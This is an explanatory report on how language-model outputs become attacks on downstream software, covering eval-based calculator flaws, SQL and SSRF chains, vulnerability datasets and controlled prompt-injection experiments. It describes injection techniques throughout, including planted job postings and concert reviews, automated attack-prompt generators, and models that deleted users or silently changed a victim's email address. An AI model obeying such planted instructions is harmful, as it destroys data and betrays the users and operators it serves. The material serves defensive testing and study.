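# Automated search for language model outputs that harm downstream applications

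## How a model's output becomes another program's input

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and writes text. In a chat window, a person reads the result. Many programs instead pass it to other software. For example, a database runs it as a query, a browser renders it as part of a page, or a shell executes it as a command. An LLM-integrated application is a program that calls an LLM and uses its output in later steps. The downstream component is the part of the application, or the outside service, that receives the output and acts on it.

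Some model outputs do damage when a downstream component acts on them. Because inputs are easy to test on a model, an attacker can automate the search for ones that produce such outputs, and a developer can run the same search before release. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from older work on web security, which has dealt for decades with programs that mishandle text from outside sources.

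### One request, step by step

A developer building an assistant that answers questions about household bills might give it a calculator, a function called `calculate` that takes an arithmetic expression and returns the result. The shortest way to write this function in Python is to pass the expression to `eval`, a built-in function that runs any string as a Python expression. `eval` returns 1014 for "12 * 84.50", but it will also run an expression that deletes a folder.

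Suppose a user asks an application what twelve payments of 84.50 come to. The application first builds a prompt by filling the gaps in a fixed template. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write the model call as o = M(T[p1, ..., pn]), where T is the prompt template, the p's are the values that the program inserts while running (here, the user's question), M is the model, and o is the output that later code consumes. The template describes a calculator tool and how to request it, so in this case o is a structured request that names the tool and gives "12 * 84.50" as the argument. Application code parses the request, extracts the argument and passes it to `calculate`. It then sends the result back to the model, which writes the reply.

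A user's message might instead ask for the value of a valid Python expression that is not a sum. The model may refuse, ignore the odd part, or copy the expression into the argument, in which case `eval` runs it. A tester can find out which by using an expression whose only effect is to create an empty file with an unusual name. That file is a harmless marker, a recognisable test value that shows data got all the way through without doing damage.

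GitLab's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026) describes a real case much like this one in PraisonAI, a framework for building teams of agents (LLM programs that choose which tools to call). PraisonAI's official example server accepted messages from anyone on the network and passed them to an agent that had a `calculate(expression)` tool built on `eval`. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the model, a single request without a login led the model to call the tool, and the marker file appeared on the server. The advisory limits its claim to the official example and to deployments that also combine a public server without authentication and an unsafe tool. Version 4.6.40 fixed the vulnerability.

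Calculators seem prone to this mistake. LangChain, a popular library for building LLM applications, had it three years earlier. Prompt injection into the library's maths component could execute arbitrary code through Python's `exec`, according to *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The security vendor Aikido found a less visible version in the calculator of a toolkit named strands-agents-tools. The calculator passed the model's expression to SymPy, a mathematics library whose parsing ends up evaluating Python, so a developer who searched the calculator's own code for `eval` could easily have missed the problem. The fix was an allowlist of constructs and a more restricted parser.

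### Sources, sinks and what the model does in between

A source is a point where text that an attacker can influence enters the program. A sink is an operation that can do damage if it receives such text. In the example, the message box is the source and the `eval` call is the sink. Data that derives from a source carries taint, and taint analysis traces whether tainted data can reach a sink. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) places LLM applications in this tradition, with the model as a new supplier of untrusted input to sinks that software already had. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.)

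Tracing data through a model call is difficult because taint analysis follows data by reading the code that transforms it, and a model call contains no such code. Xu and colleagues therefore compare only the model's input and output. They distinguish five degrees to which an inserted value survives: the model copies it word for word, rewrites it with the same meaning, compresses it, reduces it to a signal such as a score, or leaves no trace of it. In the calculator example, a marker expression works if the model copies it, but a paraphrase might still run or might be a syntax error. If the application asks the model only for a rating from 1 to 5, the expression cannot reach the calculator, though an attacker may still push the rating up or down.

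To cause harm, an output must have the right form as well as survive. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a flaw in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. If the model turned an attacker's message into a call to the assistant's command tool, the assistant ran the command, but it would not have done so if the model had only mentioned the command in prose.

So the harm occurs only if an input gets through, the output takes the right form, and a component mishandles it. This is called a chained failure. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, analyzed eight classic web vulnerabilities this way and concluded that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself. In some settings with tools, they call the model a confused deputy, an old term for a program that uses its legitimate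 authority on behalf of someone who has none.

Any automated test also needs an oracle, the check that determines whether a trial produced the failure. For the calculator, it can be one line of code that looks for the marker file. Reading the model's reply is much less reliable, because the model can write that it ran an expression when nothing ran, or apologise and decline after the tool has already run it.

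### Two ways in

In the simplest case, the attacker is the user and types the attack into the message box. Attacking the calculator may not even require a trick, since the tool is meant to evaluate expressions. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a guidance page from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, gives a similar example in which a user simply asks a database's chat interface to delete all the tables. If nothing checks the query that the model writes, the tables will be deleted.

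The other route is through content that the application reads, such as a web page, a file or a database record. The attacker plants text there and may never use the application. When somebody else makes an ordinary request, the application fetches the planted text to answer it and puts that text in the prompt next to the developer's instructions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an earlier experiment by Pedro and colleagues in which a planted database record led a chatbot to falsely tell later visitors that there were no job postings. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a web page contains instructions that lead the model summarising it to send parts of the user's conversation to the attacker's server.

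Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's, and it can arrive by either route. OWASP's definition is wider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), it covers any input that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even if a legitimate user typed it without malice. Under the narrower definition, a chained failure can happen without prompt injection, as when the user asks for the tables to be deleted. In another case, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed rather than observed, a forged web request writes false entries directly into an agent's stored memory, and the model picks them up in a later session.

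The route an attacker uses affects how well they can search. An attacker using the message box can try one phrasing after another and watch the replies, while one who plants a web page has to wait for a visitor and may learn nothing about what happened. This difficulty protects open-source applications less, because the attacker can install a copy, connect it to the same model and search on that copy. The tester's list of sources has to include everything the template pulls in, and the message box is often the smallest part of that.

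### What LLM05:2025 and CWE-1426 cover

OWASP defines improper output handling as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of model output before it passes to other components. Its examples include output that is passed to a system shell or `eval`, a browser or an SQL database, or used in a file path or an email template. Its first recommendation is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions.

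In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list of ten risks, which moved improper output handling from fifth place (LLM05) to tenth (LLM10:2026) and gave the LLM05 label to data and model poisoning. A test report that cites "LLM05" without a year is therefore ambiguous. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the entry on improper output handling now explicitly covers terminals that interpret control sequences in the output and programs that automatically fetch links the model writes. Another vendor's summary, Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), separates this entry fairly clearly from its neighbours: it covers unsafe use of output, while output that is merely wrong belongs under misinformation and checks on what goes into the model belong under prompt injection.

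The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software mistakes that the nonprofit MITRE maintains, also has an entry for this problem, *CWE-1426*. It covers products that call a generative AI component and fail to check that its outputs fit "the intended security, content, or privacy policy". The word "content" makes this entry broader than OWASP's category, since an application that publishes abusive replies could fall under it even if it has no vulnerable component.

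MITRE discourages filing real vulnerabilities under CWE-1426. It asks analysts to look first for the root cause, which is often an older weakness, such as CWE-94 (code injection) when a component parses and executes the output, CWE-116 when the product should have escaped the output, or CWE-77 (command injection) for most prompt injection. It also compares many of these cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an application stores an attacker's text harmlessly and a later query executes it as code. Consistent with this advice, *CVE-2026-47391 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the PraisonAI flaw under CWE-95 (injection into `eval`) and CWE-306 (missing authentication), so a search for CWE-1426 alone will not find it.

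When a model writes insults or instructions for a crime, the text itself is the harm, and a person or another model has to judge how bad it is. In a chained failure, the harm comes from what the downstream program does with the text, which can look as ordinary as a file path, a line of SQL or an expression with brackets. A filter for offensive language would not catch the marker expression from the calculator example, and nobody would report it if it appeared in a chat window. The oracle is simpler, though, because it only has to check whether the file exists.

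### The search loop

Attackers and testers use the same loop, in which a program generates inputs, runs each one through the application, checks the effect, and uses the results to choose the next inputs. The starting inputs are called seeds. An automatic change to a seed, such as swapping a word, translating it into another language, or moving it within a longer document, is called a mutation. Running many generated inputs through ordinary software in this way and watching for a defined failure is called fuzzing, and tools now exist that fuzz LLM-integrated applications.

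The feedback step uses the results of one round to choose the messages for the next, so the search doesn't rely on guessing alone. Suppose that none of the first fifty messages to the bill assistant produces the marker file. The log shows that most messages never led to a tool call, a few led to a call with an ordinary sum, and two led to a call that contained part of the marker expression. Those two become the seeds for the next round. Developers searching their own software have the advantage of reading these differences in the log, whereas an attacker outside the application usually sees only the replies and has to infer them.

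Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, describes the search for malicious instructions as an optimisation problem over a discrete space of texts. Because the space is discrete, the search can't improve a sentence by continuous adjustment, so it has to propose whole variants and test them. Maloyan's evolutionary algorithm mixes small edits to the text with paraphrases of it. It succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts without access to the internals of its target, a small model (Gemma-3-4B) that grades other models' answers. The result shows what this kind of search can do, but it is little evidence of how well the search would work against calculators or databases.

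### The arithmetic of repeated trials

Call p the probability that one trial ends in the failure. If the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each trial has a 1% chance of making the application misbehave, 300 independent trials have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once, and 69 trials have about a 50% chance. An application that behaves properly 99 times out of 100 therefore offers very little protection against someone who can automate their attempts.

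For a chained failure, p is the product of the probabilities of each step. If the model passes the attacker's expression to the tool in one trial out of 20, and the code that parses the argument lets it through one time in five, p is 1%. Better training of the model might cut the first factor by ten. The attacker would then need about 3,000 trials for the same 95% chance of success, which a script may well get through overnight. A calculator that accepts only numbers and arithmetic signs makes the second factor zero, so the attack fails however many times it is tried. For this reason, Infosecurity Magazine reports, OWASP advises assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and limiting what its outputs can reach.

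The tester has the reverse problem of working out how large p could still be after n trials without a failure. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore puts p below roughly 1% at 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the procedure. If p were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would occur at most about one time in 20.

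A bound of 1% offers little assurance. If the true p is 0.1%, a tester who runs 300 trials will see no successful attacks about 74% of the time and may reasonably report a clean result. An attacker who runs 3,000 trials has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the tester also needs to run 3,000 trials and see no successful attacks.

All of this assumes that trials are independent and share a single p, but in practice p differs from one input to the next. In an extreme case, ten of 1,000 phrasings of the same request always cause the failure and the other 990 never do, so the average p is 1%. A tester who picks one phrasing at random and repeats it 300 times has a 1% chance of finding the problem, because every repeat gives the same result as the first trial. A tester who uses the same number of trials to try 300 different phrasings has about a 97% chance.

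Real models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same input can fail on one run and pass on the next. Repeating an input can therefore reveal failures that a single run misses, and it is the only way to measure how often a known input triggers a rare failure. But when p varies between inputs, repeating one randomly chosen input is still less likely to find a failure than the formula predicts from the average p. Drawing a new random input for every trial matches the formula. If the developer has set the randomness to its minimum, 300 repeats may reveal little more than one trial.

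The 3/n rule has the same limit because it bounds the average failure rate only over the mix of inputs the tester sampled. Maloyan likewise ties the measured success rate to a fixed family of attacks, but an attacker can use attacks outside that family. The rule also assumes that inputs are independent, while a search with feedback deliberately chooses each input based on the results of previous ones. A guided search that finds no failures is still evidence, often better evidence than random sampling, but neither 3/n nor any equally simple formula applies to it.

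Susceptibility also depends on the model. It varied substantially when Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran five attack scenarios against one test application with seven different models. A clean result therefore applies only to the model tested, and GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the catalogue entry for prompt injection, recommends testing again whenever a developer switches models or updates the weights.

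## What vulnerability records and incident reports show

Public databases list thousands of flaws in AI software. Most records carry a CVE number, an identifier that lets different databases refer to the same flaw. The large majority of these records describe ordinary bugs that have nothing to do with what a model writes, so counting them is a poor way to find out how common chained failures are.

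Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, went through the records by hand to separate the two. They started with the 230 open-source projects listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws in AI software. They searched three databases for these projects, matching names only against the affected-product field, and found 1,489 records in GitHub's database, 550 in the NVD and 1,751 in OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities). Merging duplicates left 2,888 distinct flaws.

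Five researchers, each with more than three years of experience in vulnerability analysis, labelled every flaw independently. They identified where the attacker gets in, reconstructed the steps from there to the dangerous operation, and decided whether those steps involved a model. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus, and didn't count a flaw as needing the model if the evidence was weak. They judged 2,772 of the 2,888 flaws to be unrelated to LLMs. Of the remaining 116, 41 need a model as a step in the exploit, which is 1.4% of the original collection. The 116 make up the LiLCVE dataset, which the team also used to test automatic repair tools.

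### Taking the model out of the attack

The study defines its 41 "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities as those "triggered by the action of LLMs". A practical test is whether the attack would still work without the model.

CVE-2023-29374 is a vulnerability in LangChain's maths component, which asked a model to turn a user's question into Python and then ran the result with `exec`. Users could only send questions, so they could get code into `exec` only through the model's output.

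CVE-2024-11394 affects Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, but it fails the test because the attack doesn't require the model to generate any output. The attacker hides code in a model file in the Trax format, and the code runs when the victim loads the file. Programs had this problem with untrusted files long before LLMs existed.

The other flaws in the group of 75 are just as familiar. In Open WebUI, a chat interface, an attacker could write files to the wrong place through an ordinary request. In LiteLLM, which passes requests on to different model providers, an attacker could use a parameter to make the server contact an address of their choice.

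The definition is ambiguous because the paper's introduction says that exploitation "must involve" a model, which is stricter than "triggered by". If an attacker could reach the same unsafe function through the model or through a direct request, the flaw would not meet the stricter wording but might meet the looser one. With only 41 cases, classifying a few such flaws differently could noticeably change the percentages.

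Searching by label misses most of the relevant flaws, though it would be quicker than reading thousands of records. GCVE lists only 19 records under CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, while the reviewers found more than twice as many flaws in 230 projects. The newest of the GCVE records shown dates from October 2026.

An earlier dataset, LLMSCBench, also contained many unrelated records. To build it, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face's sharing site, traced the 8,862 libraries they depend on, and matched these libraries to 1,229 vulnerability records. The LiLCVE team, which includes several of the same people, later reported that only 11 of the 1,229 records describe vulnerabilities whose exploits require a model.

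That is 0.9%, close to LiLCVE's 1.4%, but neither figure estimates how many LLM-integrated applications have chained failures. The denominators depend on which software the researchers included. LLMSCBench covers everything the applications install, including the image library Pillow, which has the most critical flaws. A collection without image libraries would have a higher percentage with the same number of chained failures.

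*Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower set of software, applications built around agents. It classifies 221 real vulnerabilities into 14 types with 15 root causes, across seven components. These include vulnerabilities of every kind, so the total shouldn't be compared with LiLCVE's 41. The paper defines a category for flaws in which model output flows into a tool, but Ma and colleagues consider it too limited for their purpose. It would leave out, for example, a reply that a browser renders unsafely.

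### Five classes of chained failure

LiLCVE divides the 41 flaws according to what happens to the model's output.

| Class | Flaws | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | The application runs it, for example with `exec` or `eval` |
| Generated queries | 7 | A database executes it, for example as SQL |
| Agent or tool actions | 7 | It selects a tool or supplies the arguments for a privileged action |
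| Output rendering | 4 | An interface displays it as HTML, Markdown or other active content |
| Output parsing or dispatch | 3 | A parser or callback interprets it unsafely |

The classes overlap more than the table shows. For instance, a reviewer could reasonably put PraisonAI's calculator in either the first class or the third. Generated code would still be the largest class if some entries were reclassified, but the seven tool actions might not still outnumber the four rendering flaws.

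Of the 41 flaws that need the model, 27 (65.9%) carry one of four injection labels: code injection (CWE-94), SQL injection (CWE-89), command injection (CWE-77) or the general category for injection (CWE-74). The 75 flaws that don't need the model are much more like those in ordinary software, with many errors in file paths, web requests and resource limits. The operations that turn model output into damage are mostly ones that security tools already looked for long before LLMs, which is fairly good news for testers.

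### LangChain and Langroid: running what the model writes

Users were discussing the LangChain flaw on GitHub before it had a CVE number, and INCIBE's entry cites two of those discussions. One user's report showed that a single plainly worded request could run a system command, according to the blog post *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain*. The post also warned that another LangChain component ran Python written by the model, and that the database component was vulnerable to SQL injection.

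The developers had trouble agreeing on a fix because the component worked by running code. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* follows the argument across several GitHub threads. Contributors proposed running the code in a restricted version of Python, in a stripped-down container, or in WebAssembly, a format designed to isolate programs. Others objected that one proposed fix was incomplete. Three of the threads ended with a reply from an automated account.

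Langroid, another framework for building LLM applications, had a similar flaw two years later. One of its agents, `LanceDocChatAgent`, asks the model for a query plan that includes a field, `dataframe_calc`, for a calculation to run on a table of results. Langroid passed this field to the `eval` function of pandas, a Python library for working with tables. An attacker who got the model to write a malicious expression in the field could run commands on the host. NVD's *CVE-2025-46725* states that version 0.53.15 cleans the expression by default "to tackle the most common attack vectors", and that the developers added warnings to the documentation.

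In July 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) described another vulnerability in Langroid, affecting its document store and the agent that answers questions about tables. When the `full_eval` setting was on, Langroid gave `eval` an empty list of local names to limit what the model's expression could do. But Python also looks up names in a global list, and it adds its built-in functions there unless the programmer prevents it, so the expression could still run system commands. The flaw affects all versions before 0.65.2 and has the maximum severity score of 10.

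After the 2025 fix, a tester who replayed the original attack would presumably have seen it fail and might have marked the problem as solved. But the agent was still evaluating text that the model wrote, and a different expression or a neighbouring component could lead to the same result. An agent that has to do arbitrary calculations on tables can't be restricted as tightly as the bill assistant's calculator.

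Both cases belong to the largest class. For generated queries, Ma and colleagues describe CVE-2024-12909, a flaw in a finance chatbot module for the LlamaIndex framework. The module used the model to write SQL and ran it directly, so an attacker could use prompt injection to choose the query and ultimately execute code.

### vLLM: a flaw in reading the tool call

vLLM, a program for running models on a server, had a vulnerability in the code that parses the model's tool requests, which an application's developer might never think to check. Part of this code's job is to convert each argument to the right type of value, such as a number or a list.

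The parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model for programming, used Python's `eval` for arguments whose type it didn't recognise. An argument that contained code would therefore run during the conversion. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) gives three conditions for the attack:

- The operator has switched on automatic tool calling.
- The operator has selected this particular parser.
- The tool's description gives the argument no type, or one that the parser doesn't recognise.

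If all three conditions hold, a logged-in user who gets the model to write code as an argument can run that code on the server. The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, affects versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and version 0.10.1.1 fixes it.

Unlike in the calculator case, the code runs while vLLM is still parsing the model's tool call, before the application receives it. If the application checks every argument or asks the user to approve each call, it does so too late to stop the code from running. The tool itself can be harmless, so a tester who examined only the application's code and tools would find nothing wrong. The test also has to include the server that runs the model.

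OSV classifies the vLLM flaw as unsafe deserialisation, the same kind of weakness as the model-file flaw in Transformers that fails LiLCVE's test. But the attacker in Transformers supplies a file, whereas the attacker in vLLM has to get the model to write the code. This is another reason to reconstruct the exploit instead of relying on the label.

### How severe the flaws are

Databases usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, with scores of 9 or more classed as critical. Of the 41 flaws that need the model, 21 (51.2%) are critical. This is a higher share than for other software, but the size of the gap is unclear because the paper gives two sets of figures. In the body of the revised version, the critical share is 28.8 percentage points higher than the average for other flaws in LLM software and 35.1 points higher than for conventional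 software. The abstract still gives 15.5 and 30.3.

The figures in the body are probably the current ones. They imply that about 22% of the other flaws in LLM software are critical, while the abstract implies about 36%. LLMSCBench consists almost entirely of such flaws, and 18% of its records with a score (207 of 1,144) are critical, which is much closer to the body's figure.

Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, the 51.2% would be imprecise, and the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 36% and 66%. But the flaws are a selected group. Nearly half involve running code that the model wrote, and a flaw that lets an attacker run arbitrary code tends to get a very high score whether or not a model is involved. The high average may therefore reflect what these applications do with output more than any special danger in using a model.

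Scores also depend on the version of the scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) lists the first Langroid flaw at 9.8 (critical) under CVSS 3 but 8.1 (high) under CVSS 4. The newer score is lower partly because it takes into account that nobody had reported an exploit.

The context of a particular deployment can matter even more. The vLLM flaw scores 8.8, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* explains that it isn't critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. But suppose a company runs a public chatbot that logs in to its vLLM server with the chatbot's own credentials and passes on whatever visitors type. A visitor can then try to influence the tool call without an account on the server, so the login requirement offers little protection.

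### Whether attackers have used these flaws

The records contain very little evidence of real attacks. In the history of *CVE-2023-29374*, an assessment from February 2025 lists exploitation of the LangChain flaw as "none", almost two years after the flaw was published. The CVSS 4 score for Langroid's 2025 flaw marks exploitation as "unreported". OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-9141* shows that the vLLM flaw isn't in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

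None of this rules out unrecorded attacks. An attack appears in a record only if someone notices it, traces it to the right flaw and makes it public. Chained failures may be harder than usual to notice and trace, because the attacker's message can look like an ordinary question and the dangerous command comes from the victim's own software.

Demonstrations are easier to find than attacks. The PraisonAI advisory included one, though it used the project's example server rather than a company's product. Quarkslab, a French security company, went further in a red team exercise, in which testers act as attackers. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes how the team started with a low-privileged account and took over an administrator's account by combining several flaws in the LLM and the surrounding web application. The first weakness was trust in the model, and the web flaws let the team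 complete the attack. This is strong evidence that chained failures can lead to a full compromise in practice, but a single exercise doesn't show how many other applications could be compromised the same way.

People appear to have found the Quarkslab chain and the LangChain flaw by hand. The discovery field for the first Langroid flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025) is "UNKNOWN", and the vLLM entries from OSV and Red Hat give no method either. These records are therefore not enough to determine what share of chained failures automated search has found.

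Even less is known about attackers' own use of automation. The LangChain assessment is marked "yes" under "Automatable", which means that an attacker was judged able to automate the exploit, not that anyone has been seen doing so. None of these records describes an attacker who generated inputs, watched the results and refined the next attempt. The argument that attackers will do this is based on how few resources such a search needs and how well it works for researchers.

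### Flaws that never reach a database

LiLCVE can include only flaws that someone found, reported and published. Its 230 projects all come from a bounty platform, and bounties attract researchers to the projects that pay and probably to the flaws that pay well. This could raise the share of critical flaws. The records cover only 2023 to 2025, so they exclude the flaw in PraisonAI's calculator and the second Langroid flaw, which came later.

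The largest gap in these records is in finished products. When a company finds a flaw in a service that runs on its own computers, it can fix the flaw for every customer at once and may never publish a record. Rendering flaws could be especially underrepresented, since many open-source frameworks leave the display of replies to whoever builds the final application. The fact that LiLCVE contains only four rendering cases is therefore weak evidence that these flaws are rare.

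LLMSCBench gives a partial view of finished applications through complaints that users posted on Hugging Face and GitHub. A keyword search found 459 candidate issues for the applications, and manual checking left 50. The categories include unsafe handling of model output, and four issues concern prompt injection or manipulation. But most users would not recognise a chained failure. They might complain about a strange reply, but they would not know to report an assistant that silently sent their data elsewhere.

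Finally, a vulnerability record gives no estimate of how often an attack works. It shows that a component mishandles a certain output, but the attacker still has to get the model to produce that output. Ma and colleagues deliberately leave this step out when they test patches. They replay fixed malicious outputs so that a live model's random variation doesn't affect the result. An attack on a flaw with a score of 9.8 might therefore work on the first attempt with one model and take thousands with another.

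## Controlled experiments on test applications

Researchers run controlled experiments to measure how often an attacker can get a model to produce a harmful output. They build an application, or install an existing one, so that they know every step between the message box and the database or network. They vary one thing at a time (the input, the model or the defence) and count the harmful outputs. If a message works with one model but not with another in an otherwise identical application, the difference comes from the model.

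The number of failures an experiment counts depends on its oracle. A text-level oracle checks what the model wrote, such as whether the reply contains a particular phrase. An effect-level oracle checks what happened downstream, such as whether a row disappeared from a table or a request appeared in a server's log. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used a test environment with effect-level checks so that a tool call the model had made up would not count as a successful attack. Text-level oracles are easier to set up, because the tester doesn't have to build anything behind the model, but they cover only the first part of a chained failure.

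### From a question to a database query

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, tested a small job marketplace with a chatbot. They first posted the study in 2023 and published it at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025. The database had one table of users and one of job postings, and the chatbot's connection could read both and run any type of SQL statement. LangChain put the database's structure and the visitor's question into a prompt, extracted a query from the model's reply, ran it, and sent the results back to the model, which wrote the answer. The model got one query per question in LangChain's "chain" version and could run several in the "agent" version.

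The team reported seven attacks. Three were plain requests to delete a table, change records or copy the users table, and LangChain's default prompt did nothing to stop them. Two got around rules the team had added to the prompt against changing data and reading other users' data. The last two used text planted in a job posting. One led the chatbot to tell other visitors that there were no jobs. The other led it to replace a victim's email address and hide the change. This last attack takes several queries, so it works only on the agent.

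The team ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5. Every attack succeeded every time, except that the false answer about jobs worked in only 60% of runs on the agent. The perfect scores are weak evidence of how often an arbitrary attack would work, because the team chose these seven as examples from many attempts, and the added rules stopped some of the others. The team also set the model's randomness to zero, so 20 runs may provide little more evidence than one. But a single reliable attack shows that rules in a prompt can't protect a database.

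The oracle can confirm a deleted table or a changed email address by checking the database. The false answer doesn't change the database, so the oracle has to check the text of the reply. This is the right check here because the harm is in what the visitor reads.

The team then tried the four harder attacks on seven models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu. The first five could run both versions of the chatbot reliably, and all five were vulnerable to all four attacks, though GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run the agent. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the victim's address, but the model then either mentioned the change in its answer or repeated the update without ever answering. A tester who read only the replies might have mistaken the hijacked account for a malfunction.

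These results are now mostly of historical interest. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 and none worked, although they didn't try to improve the prompts. The chatbot's permissions are still a risk, because a better model on the same connection could delete any table if someone found a way to make it do so.

### Five real applications and an automated attacker

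Pedro and colleagues also looked for these flaws in five open-source applications from GitHub, including Dataherald, qabot and Na2SQL. They installed local copies to avoid attacking live services. Two hired security analysts practised on the job marketplace and then had up to three hours each per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of application, model and applicable attack, and every application had at least one vulnerability.

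Some attacks were impossible because of how the applications were written. Dataherald's code blocks queries that change data, so the false answer was the only attack tested that could work. Na2SQL runs exactly one query per question, which rules out the email attack.

To see whether a program could do the analysts' job, the team fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, to write attack prompts. The training data came from 361 prompts aimed at the job marketplace, 75 of which had worked. For each of the 23 scenarios, the model could write and test up to 40 prompts. It succeeded in nine of the 11 scenarios with GPT-3.5, but only two of the 12 with GPT-4.

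If the attempts were independent, 40 straight failures in a scenario would put the generator's success rate there below about 7%, at 95% confidence. Yet the analysts succeeded in 11 of the 12 scenarios where the generator failed. When an automated attacker finds nothing, the cause can therefore be a weak attacker as easily as a safe application. The paper describes no feedback between attempts, so the generator was sampling prompts, and a guided search might have done better.

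### What the defences cost

The team built four defences into LangChain. Two of them are ordinary code that handles the model's query before the database does:

- **Query checking** can reject everything except `SELECT` statements, which read data without changing it. It took 0.7 milliseconds on average and stopped the attacks that write to the database.
- **Query rewriting** replaces a sensitive table with a subquery that returns only the current user's rows. It took 1.87 milliseconds and stopped attempts to read other people's data.

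The third defence puts the user's own data in the prompt in advance, so the model needs to query the database less. This protects private data too, but a long prompt costs more and takes longer to process.

None of these three stops the false answer about jobs, because the chatbot runs an ordinary query and the attack is in the results. The team therefore used a second model as a guard to check the results for planted instructions before the chatbot reads them. On 60 planted prompts written by the analysts, GPT-3.5 as guard caught 55% when given only the results, 88% when also given the visitor's question, and 100% when it had to write a short assessment before deciding. With the same changes, GPT-4 went from 98% to 93%, a difference of about three prompts that could easily be chance. The best version raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, so by the 3/n rule its false-alarm rate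 on similar results is probably below 2%.

The guard is much slower than the parsers. It took 147 seconds to check the 60 prompts, or about 2.5 seconds each. Running a small classifier first, and calling the guard only if the classifier found nothing, cut the total to 64 seconds. The paper reports this as 0.43 seconds per sample, but 64 seconds over 60 prompts is about 1.1 seconds each. The saving would mostly disappear in normal use, because nearly all results in a real application are harmless and a harmless result has to pass both checks.

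The analysts wrote those 60 prompts to fool the chatbot and had no reason to try to fool the guard, so the 100% result is weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who knows it is there. The `SELECT`-only parser doesn't have this weakness in the same way, because a query that deletes a table has to contain a command the parser rejects, however the attacker phrased the request.

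### TicketOracle: one application, seven models

TicketOracle, published by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian in August 2026, tests different models in the same application, a concert website whose assistant has a single tool. The tool takes a web address, sends the request from the server, and returns the content. The same server runs an administrative service that lists and deletes users. Outsiders can't connect to this service, but the assistant can because it runs on the same machine.

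This allows server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach. In four of the five scenarios, the attacker uses the chat box to make the assistant check whether a port is open, fetch private user records, delete a user, or send a "blind" request that has an effect but returns nothing. In the fifth, the attacker plants instructions in a concert review, and an ordinary visitor later asks about the concert.

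The researchers ran ten trials per model and scenario in April 2026. They also tested a hardened prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. This prompt blocked all four direct attacks on every model, so the table compares the two prompts only for the planted review.

| Model | Port check | Private records | Deletion | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, hardened prompt |
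|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's result in one scenario does not reliably predict its result in another. GPT-oss never revealed the private records, but it carried out the deletion all ten times. A tester who tried only the data leak would have missed that strangers could delete the application's users.

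Zero successes in ten trials is limited evidence that a model resists these prompts. Ten independent trials would still allow a success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and these trials were not independent, because the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times in one conversation. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals shrank from long explanations to almost single words, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. The researchers also did not refine their prompts against GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models that refused, so the experiment did not test whether these models would resist an automated search.

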